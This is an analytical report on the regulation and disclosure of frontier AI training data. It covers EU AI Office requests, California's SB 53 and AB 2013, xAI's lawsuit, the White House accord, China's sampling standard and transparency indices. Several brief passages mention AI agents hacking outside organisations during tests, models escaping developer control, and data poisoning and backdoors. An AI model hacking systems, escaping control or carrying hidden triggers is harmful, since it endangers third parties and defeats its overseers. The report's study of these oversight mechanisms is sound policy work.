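
The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. Another set concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, adds that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

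On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports. Withholding the names protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents the public from knowing which summaries published since then were responses to a request.

The Commission chose to start with companies that had published no detailed summary and had stayed out of the talks. That is sensible for a new regulator, because it is easy to prove that a summary is missing. But it is still unclear what will happen to a company that publishes a vague one. This matters more for frontier AI, since most of the largest developers have now published something.

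Later steps mostly concerned AI agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. In September the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not list training data among the subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

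No fine over a training summary is publicly known so far, but the Commission is considering changes to copyright law that would affect what developers gain from vague summaries. It ran a consultation until 3 November 2026 on options that include independent audits, new record-keeping duties and disclosure in court, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). One option is a presumption, linked to the existing transparency duties, that a developer used a work unless it can show otherwise. At present, an author has to prove what is in a dataset they cannot see, so a vague summary helps the developer. Under the presumption, a developer could lose a case because its records are too poor to show that it didn't use the work.

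The Commission has not endorsed any of these options. Calea Europeană's *Germania și alte zece state membre solicită Comisiei Europene* reports that eleven member states want a legislative proposal as soon as possible, and that the Commission's work programme includes a package that covers copyright, scheduled for the second quarter of 2027. Refresher's *Zarábajú miliardy na cudzej práci* reports that thirteen states, again led by Germany, have asked the Commission to consider a legal right to payment for creators whose work developers use in training. To pay the right people, developers would need much better records of whose work they used than the current summaries provide.

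## US state laws and the 2026 White House accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. Two California laws that bear on training data took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish documentation about their training data.

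### Frameworks that companies must follow

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law.

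The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- following national and international standards and the industry's consensus best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
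- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes;
- managing risks from its own internal use of its models.

Training data is not on the law's list of subjects. A company could describe a data filter as a mitigation, but the law ties mitigations to assessment results, which usually come too late to affect pre-training. The first subject on the list might eventually matter more, because developers would have to explain how they approach filtering out weapons information if it became a consensus best practice.

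California also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, acted without meaningful oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore leaves CSAM, privacy and copyright to other laws.

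The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A developer could cite this exclusion to defend keeping a public web page about a pathogen in its training data, as long as the model only repeats the page. The defence is much weaker if the model combines fifty public pages into a plan that none of them contains.

### How a written data practice becomes enforceable

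Suppose a developer writes in its framework that before every pre-training run it will remove all documents that its biosecurity classifier scores above 0.8, but later trains a model on new web pages without running the classifier. SB 53 didn't require it to have a classifier, but it has failed to comply with its own framework, so California's Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer also announced that it had filtered all the data, that false statement could be a separate violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

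If the framework had promised only "appropriate data controls", the company could argue that refusal training and filters on the model's answers made the classifier unnecessary, and the Attorney General would have to prove otherwise. The vaguer promise would make the lawsuit much harder to win, even though the company's conduct was the same. Amazon's framework lists a "rigorous data review process" as one example of a safeguard, which is closer to the vaguer promise.

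A lawyer reviewing a draft framework therefore has a good reason to delete the sentence about the classifier. Data is not a required subject, so leaving the sentence out carries no penalty. This is a drawback of enforcing promises that companies write for themselves. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which explains how the company meets California's requirements, has no rule about what may enter a training dataset. That is only weak evidence of a chilling effect, because few companies had such rules before SB 53.

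The penalty may also be too small to change companies' behavior much. According to the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Repeating a training run can cost far more (about $8.4 million for gpt-oss-120b, at the chip price assumed earlier), so a company that discovered the missing filter after training might find it cheaper to pay the penalty. Penalties could exceed the cost of retraining if a court counted many violations, but the law does not define what counts as a single violation.

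Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer could drop the classifier this way if it published its reasons.

The Attorney General would first need to learn that the company had skipped the filter. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares web data might not qualify, and the late amendments removed protection for contractors. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which could preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

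### Independent audits

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

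New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped.

An auditor who measures a company against its own framework will examine training data only if the framework mentions it. If the framework promises to screen documents with a classifier, the auditor could ask for the records of each training run, sample the documents used and score them again. If it promises "appropriate data controls", the auditor might only confirm that some controls exist. Audits would make specific promises much more credible, but would give companies another reason to avoid making them. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to describe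 how the developer screens its data.

### California's training-data documentation law

AB 2013 covers more than frontier AI. It applies to any generative AI system or service that a developer has released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 and made publicly available to Californians, free or paid. The law has no computing-power or revenue threshold, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, developers include those who substantially modify a system for public use. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore have to publish its own documentation.

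The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft in US airspace, and national security systems available only to a federal entity. Every other developer must put a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website before release. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* sets out twelve items for the summary, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | What the developer must document |
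|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Contents | Number of data points, which can be a range; types of data; how the data serves the system's purpose |
| Intellectual property | Whether the data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent |
| People | Whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information |
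| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| Dates | When the data was collected; when the developer first used it |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it |

The duty covers data used to train the system and is not limited to pre-training data. Five of the twelve items require only a yes or no answer. For a model trained on a large part of the web, the answers about copyright and personal information are almost certainly yes, which readers could infer without the disclosure.

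The item on processing is the most relevant to the concerns in safety frameworks. A developer that removed virology papers to prevent misuse has to disclose that it modified the data and why. However, a reason as general as "to improve quality and safety" would probably be enough, and the developer does not have to report how much it removed or how much it missed. A developer that removed nothing can say so without further explanation.

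Conventus Law points out that California's law does not define "high-level", provides no compliance mechanism and does not mention trade secrets. The section that lists the twelve items also sets no penalty.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published their training-data summaries by January 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on one of her drawings. A summary may name a source and a collection period for her to check, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

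The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against CBRN misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done so. The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could still use hazardous information that appeared in a prompt. The second claim is right, but AB 2013 only partly solves the problem, because a summary can reveal that a developer filtered its data without revealing whether the filter worked.

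### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company made three constitutional claims: that the law takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague to follow.

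The trade-secret argument rests on the idea that a dataset is valuable partly because competitors do not know what is in it. xAI argued that the summaries would give competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. That claim is plausible for a detailed list of sources and proportions, but much less so for a statement that a dataset contains copyrighted text.

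On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case proceeded. According to PPC Land, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. The law firm Goodwin (2026) had already noted that xAI's trade-secret claim depends on whether AB 2013 requires companies to reveal secrets, yet xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the law does not explain how much a high-level summary must contain. That uncertainty supports xAI's vagueness claim but makes it harder to prove that the law forces a company to reveal any particular secret.

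The main dispute over speech was how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive because a state must show that it has a compelling reason and chose the least restrictive means. The judge instead treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. In his order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he wrote that the law gives the public information "necessary to determine whether they will use" a model or rely on it.

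This reasoning depends on people choosing between AI models partly based on training data. Some do, such as a publisher that wants to avoid a model trained on pirated books. But vague summaries will not help even that publisher, which weakens California's justification for requiring them. More detailed summaries would serve consumers better but would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. The state has to defend a level of detail in between, and it has not specified one.

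The ruling was preliminary. Lawfare notes that Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win on free-speech grounds as the case develops, and that he examined the law more closely than courts traditionally have with disclosure rules. xAI appealed in March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California told the court that the law served an important interest in transparency. In July, the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing that large technology companies control too much of what the public knows about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

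The appeals judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the outcome, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force for now. Even if xAI loses this appeal, it can continue its case in the lower court.

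### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 has no rule about training data in the terms published by the press. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company promises:

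1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
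4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives the reports.

The words "during training" refer to monitoring what the model can do and how it behaves, not to its training data. If a company chooses to count a data filter as one of its internal controls, the auditor should check it. Otherwise, the company could pass every audit without showing anyone its training data.

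The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard points out. Companies choose their own auditors, who do not need a government license. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids rigid rules that could hold back innovation. The libertarian think tank also says the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises. A promise to hire an auditor would be easier to enforce this way than a promise of "robust" controls.

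The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, so they could add data checks later. They also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the accord into law.

The companies agreed on deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Channel NewsAsia reports that they also agreed to form internal teams and announce a process for implementing the controls by the end of 2026, and that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The announced controls concern alignment and models that access systems in unexpected ways, which fits the summer's hacking incidents, but there is again no mention of data.

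Anthropic and OpenAI made further promises in November, when they joined eight other developers and six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that malfunction and develop common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's account mentions no commitment on training data, and it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the promises.

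## China's industry pledge and its sampling standard for training data

Unlike the White House accord, a pledge by Chinese companies explicitly covers training data. A Chinese national standard goes further and specifies how much data to sample and how many items may fail.

### The 2024 pledge

In December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

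One of the six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is about data. Companies promise to "detect and promptly address data poisoning incidents" and to ensure that their training data is accurate and reliable. They also promise to encrypt operational data and control access to it, which protects customers but has little to do with what a model learns.

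The promise about poisoning is welcome, but the pledge doesn't specify how companies should look for poisoned data. No developer can ensure that trillions of tokens from the web are accurate. The data commitment does not mention weapons information, abuse images or copyright.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the Seoul commitments and finds some of the wording identical. The Chinese pledge has more demanding data security provisions, but it doesn't commit companies to setting red lines for dangerous capabilities. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for the industry.

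In July 2025, 18 companies published their own accounts of how they were carrying out the pledge, with data security as one of six headings. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed it, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. CAICT promised further disclosure and "test verification".

The same month, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, published an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds promises on international cooperation and the misuse of frontier AI, but the data commitment is almost unchanged. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented under the article that the new text was a plan for future work that companies were not yet due to sign. If so, DeepSeek's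 absence doesn't show that it declined to sign.

The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it, but Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives it weight. He points out that an earlier pledge from the same alliance foreshadowed Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Detailed rules on training data, however, already existed ten months before the companies signed the new pledge.

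### The standard and who wrote it

TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, published those rules in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document later became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

The standard's drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Several of these companies also signed the industry pledge, whose data rules are far less detailed than the standard's.

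### The checks, step by step

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) applies to all data that directly trains a model, in pre-training and afterwards. Its main checks follow the data from source to training run:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the developer takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source.
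2. After collection, the developer samples the data from each source again. If more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy this time, none of that source's data may go into training.
3. The developer keeps records of where the data came from. Public datasets need a licence, purchased data needs a contract and evidence about its source, and data from users needs a record of their authorisation. Crawlers must obey robots.txt.
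4. The developer obtains consent from people whose personal information is in the data, and separate consent for sensitive information, and complies with any other conditions in law.
5. The developer filters all of the data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks.
6. An assessor tests the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

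Checking a source twice makes sense because a website can change, or a crawler can collect different pages from those in the first sample. But the standard sets no minimum size for these samples. If a developer checks only 20 pages from a website where 10% of pages break the rules, twice the limit, there is about a 39% chance that the website will pass because the sample contains no more than one bad page.

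The final standard puts its sampling test in an appendix labelled "for reference", whereas TC260 had listed the same figures among its requirements. But the newer test is broader, because it samples 4,000 items of each type rather than TC260's 4,000 from the whole dataset.

Human-labelled training data gets closer review. Reviewers sample every batch of examples that teach a model to perform tasks, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the developer must discard the batch. Each example meant to make a model safer needs approval from at least one reviewer. This is practical because these datasets are relatively small.

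### What a 96% pass mark means

A 96% pass mark allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 items. If 5% of a dataset breaks the rules, a random sample of that size will contain about 200 bad items, though the number typically varies by chance by about 14 in either direction. The sample would contain 160 or fewer bad items, and the dataset would pass, about once in 600 attempts.

| Share of dataset that breaks the rules | Expected failures in 4,000 items | Chance of passing |
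|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

A developer therefore can't skip the filtering if its sources only just meet the 5% limit. The test also takes little labor, regardless of the dataset's size. At two minutes per document, one person could check 4,000 documents in about three and a half weeks.

These figures assume that the checkers make no mistakes. If they miss a quarter of the bad items, they will find about 150 in the sample from a dataset that is 5% bad, and the dataset will pass about four times in five. The standard requires training and assessment for the people who label data, but it doesn't specify an error rate for those who do the final check.

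The software check has a different weakness, because it doesn't require a separate classifier from the one used to filter the dataset. A developer could remove everything a classifier flags and then use the same classifier for the test. The dataset would score 100% whatever the classifier had missed.

### What the sample misses

The sampling test measures how common bad material is, so it can identify a dataset full of pornography or hate speech but is nearly useless for finding material that is rare but very dangerous. If 1,000 documents in a dataset of 100 million contained detailed instructions for making a weapon, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. The assessor would need to check about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding one.

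A single failure would not by itself change the result, because the pass mark allows 160. All failures count equally, so an insulting remark about people from a particular region counts as much as a bomb recipe. Abuse images would presumably count as obscenity, so the 4% allowance would apply to them too, which looks absurd, although the developer must still filter the whole dataset for them.

The standard has no category for knowledge about biological or chemical weapons. The nearest categories are promoting terrorism and endangering national security, and an ordinary virology paper does neither. TC260 had told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could help create such weapons, but the 2025 standard dropped that passage. Poisoned documents can also look harmless when read one at a time. The standard addresses them later in development by requiring regular inspections of the model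 for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

### Provenance and consent

The tests for provenance and consent are nominally stricter because they allow no failures. The assessor checks at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and expects every one to have a record of its source. For personal information, the assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data. Every sampled item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis.

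A model trained on the open web would have difficulty passing. If only one item in a thousand contained personal information without consent or another legal basis, the sample would include about four such items, and the chance of it including none would be about 2%. Whether such a model passes therefore depends largely on how broadly regulators interpret the legal grounds other than consent.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) says it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

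The test for copyright is weaker. The assessor looks for a written policy, interviews the person responsible for it and checks that authors have a way to complain, but does not trace a sample of works to their licences. TC260 had earlier recommended that companies disclose a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data, but the 2025 standard omits this.

### How a recommended standard gains force

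China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public. As part of registration, a company must assess its service's security, and the TC260 document sets the standard for that assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The 2025 standard also supports registration. A company may be free to ignore a recommended standard, but it must still register.

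*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the process to a licensing regime and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The total had reached 538 by the end of August 2025, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a report on generative AI use in China.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under the TC260 document, at least three responsible people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of its legal review. One person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for executives to claim that they knew nothing about the data, but an in-house assessment is still not independent.

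A failed check does not automatically stop the filing. TC260 allows a company to report that it doesn't meet a provision if it explains why. The company can show that another measure works equally well, or describe how it plans to comply. It is then rated as "partially" meeting the requirements overall. The document doesn't specify whether officials should accept this result, so they can be strict with one company and lenient with another.

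Neither document requires the company to publish its assessment. The government receives the evidence, but users and foreign researchers cannot see whether a dataset passed comfortably or barely, with exactly 160 failures.

### Political speech in the count

The standard prohibits 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information, covering political speech as well as safety risks. They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the national image", along with terrorism, discrimination, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. A truthful article about a Chinese government failure could count as harming the national image.

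The standard combines different kinds of content in a single pass rate, which makes the rate hard to interpret. A dataset could fail because 5% of it is violent pornography or because 5% of it is foreign journalism about China. Someone who cared only about safety would want separate figures for each kind.

The standard gives political content particular weight in the keyword lists used for filtering. It recommends at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the group that includes subversion, terrorism and pornography, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for privacy or intellectual property, perhaps because keywords are poor at detecting either.

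The assessor also asks the model questions about China's political system, history and image that it should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Developers therefore can't remove all political material from the training data and need to keep, or add, material that the authorities find acceptable.

In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET introduces a draft of a companion standard and says the draft's idea of safety includes censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET also recognises that other risks on the TC260 list, such as bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar internationally.

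Chinese organisations tend to treat the content rules as an ordinary part of safety. Concordia AI describes the filing tests as covering content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. CAICT advises developers to reject "toxic" sources and describes a method for removing violence, discrimination and "sensitive information" from training data. "Sensitive information" can mean personal details or politically delicate material. CAICT also gives quality as a reason, citing Tsinghua University research that found pollution in 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models.

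The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which can lead readers to see agreement where there may be little. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the 2024 pledge as an example of what it considers imagined convergence between China and the West. The national standard supports this caution on training data, because it covers political content in detail and omits weapons knowledge.

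### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a process for monitoring and managing the severe risks that the standard omits. It is the laboratory's own framework, and companies do not need to follow it to complete the filing.

The technical reports that apply the framework assess models rather than datasets. For the first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Concordia AI tested biological and chemical risks. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas of risk and adds 17 harder scenarios for testing autonomous cyberattacks. Such tests could reveal a dangerous ability that was not apparent from a sample of 4,000 documents, but they would not identify which documents caused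 it.

Elmgren and colleagues called the framework and its first tests a significant step forward for China, but judged the country's safety work far less mature than that of the United States. They also wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. In November 2026, one of those companies, Zhipu (now called Z.AI), and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for models with downloadable weights. This framework may bring Z.AI closer to fulfilling its Seoul commitments.

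## How outside reviewers score compliance

Outsiders can't read the data assessments that Chinese developers send to the government. Researchers elsewhere have a similar problem, so they have mostly scored what companies publish, as the Cambridge reviewers did with the 2023 replies to the UK government. Four later projects cover many of the same companies but measure different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the pledges they made in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored what twelve safety frameworks commit companies to do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much developers disclose. The Future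 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of the four, used a panel of experts to grade companies' conduct.

| Project | What it scores | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House pledges of 16 companies | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Text of the frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% |
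| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure by 13 companies | Companies' reports to the project, or public documents | 100 indicators | Average 41 out of 100, range 14 to 95 |
| Future of Life Institute | Conduct of nine companies | Public information and a survey, to 3 June 2026 | Grades from seven experts, guided by 37 indicators | F to C+ |

### Where training data fits in

The companies made eight pledges to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Seven companies signed on in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

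None of the pledges covers training data, and Wang and colleagues took the wording of their indicators from the pledges, so they had nothing to score. The closest indicators are whether a company takes steps to "advance privacy" and "protect children". Scanning a dataset for abuse images would presumably count towards protecting children, but parental controls on a chatbot might count too.

The July pledges also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all other models already released. Even if the pledges had included a data audit, the companies would not have had to audit the data used to train their existing models.

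Stelling and colleagues used a more demanding standard, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored how well each framework identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Low scores are partly to be expected, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods and AI developers a few years.

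They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest score any of the twelve frameworks received on each criterion. It would score 51% overall, almost three times the median. On risk reduction, where a data filter would belong, it would score 54%.

This is good evidence that companies could promise much more without inventing anything new, but the frameworks contain little about training data for them to copy. A company could borrow Amazon's sentence about reviewing data and Nvidia's limits on customers' fine-tuning, but none of the frameworks contains a promise to remove a specified kind of hazardous text. Stelling and colleagues give fine-tuning, input and output filters, and monitoring as examples of safeguards against misuse. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

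The institute's 37 indicators include how a company handles users' data and whether it stops people from removing its safeguards through fine-tuning. None covers what a developer removes from its training data. For example, xAI received an F for current harms after its Grok model generated sexual images of children, but the institute does not grade companies on whether they scan their datasets for such images.

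### What developers disclose about their data

The transparency index is the most informative of the four about training data, which accounts for 20 of its 100 indicators. They fall into three groups:

- Twelve cover how the developer acquired the data. It should name its five largest sources of each type, such as public datasets, licensed material and synthetic data, and its web crawler. It should also explain how it pays the people who create data for it.
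- Three cover processing: which methods the developer used to turn raw material into training data, what each was for, and how it carried them out.
- Five cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subjects, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether the description is good enough for someone else to reproduce it.

Most companies did badly on the two groups for which Wan and colleagues report separate scores:

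| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral AI, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The three indicators on processing relate most closely to the concerns in safety frameworks, because a developer that filters out weapons information would describe the filter under them. Anthropic got no points on these indicators. It received at most three points across all 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, all for acquiring data.

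IBM is evidence that full disclosure is possible. It was the only company to name its licensed sources, and it reported that data work accounted for about $4 million of the $10 million it spent on one Granite model. But IBM mainly sells to businesses, which often want to know what they are buying, and Granite is not among the most capable models. A frontier company has more secrets to protect and may have more to fear from copyright owners. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over its training data.

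Wan and colleagues accept that lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, but argue they can't explain such large differences between companies. Their argument is convincing for companies in similar positions. Google and OpenAI both face copyright claims and intense competition, yet Google satisfied four of the twelve indicators on acquiring data and OpenAI satisfied one.

The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. A harder test could explain much of the fall, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Mistral AI prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score dropped by 37 points.

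Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. It is hard to say whether disclosure about training data got worse, since the indicators changed so much. Stanford CRFM found that companies were already secretive about training data in the two earlier editions.

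The 2025 scores also predate California's training-data law and the EU's power to fine companies that publish no summary. OpenAI should do somewhat better next time, because its summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the crawling details that one indicator requires. OpenAI would still struggle with the indicators on data sources.

Voluntary commitments seem to have had less effect. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher overall than those that didn't sign, but Wan and colleagues found that most of the difference came from information about how people use the models rather than how the companies built them.

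No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure a model's abilities. A model that has already seen a test's questions can look more capable than it is, so this omission also weakens the evidence about the finished model.

### Training on users' conversations

The Future of Life Institute lists all nine companies as training on users' inputs by default. Users who keep the default may therefore be supplying training data, including any medical or legal problems they describe to a chatbot.

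Anthropic used to be an exception, training on consumers' conversations only if they opted in or if it had flagged the conversation for breaking its rules. In August 2025 it changed the default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and users who object now have to switch off a setting labelled "Help improve Claude".

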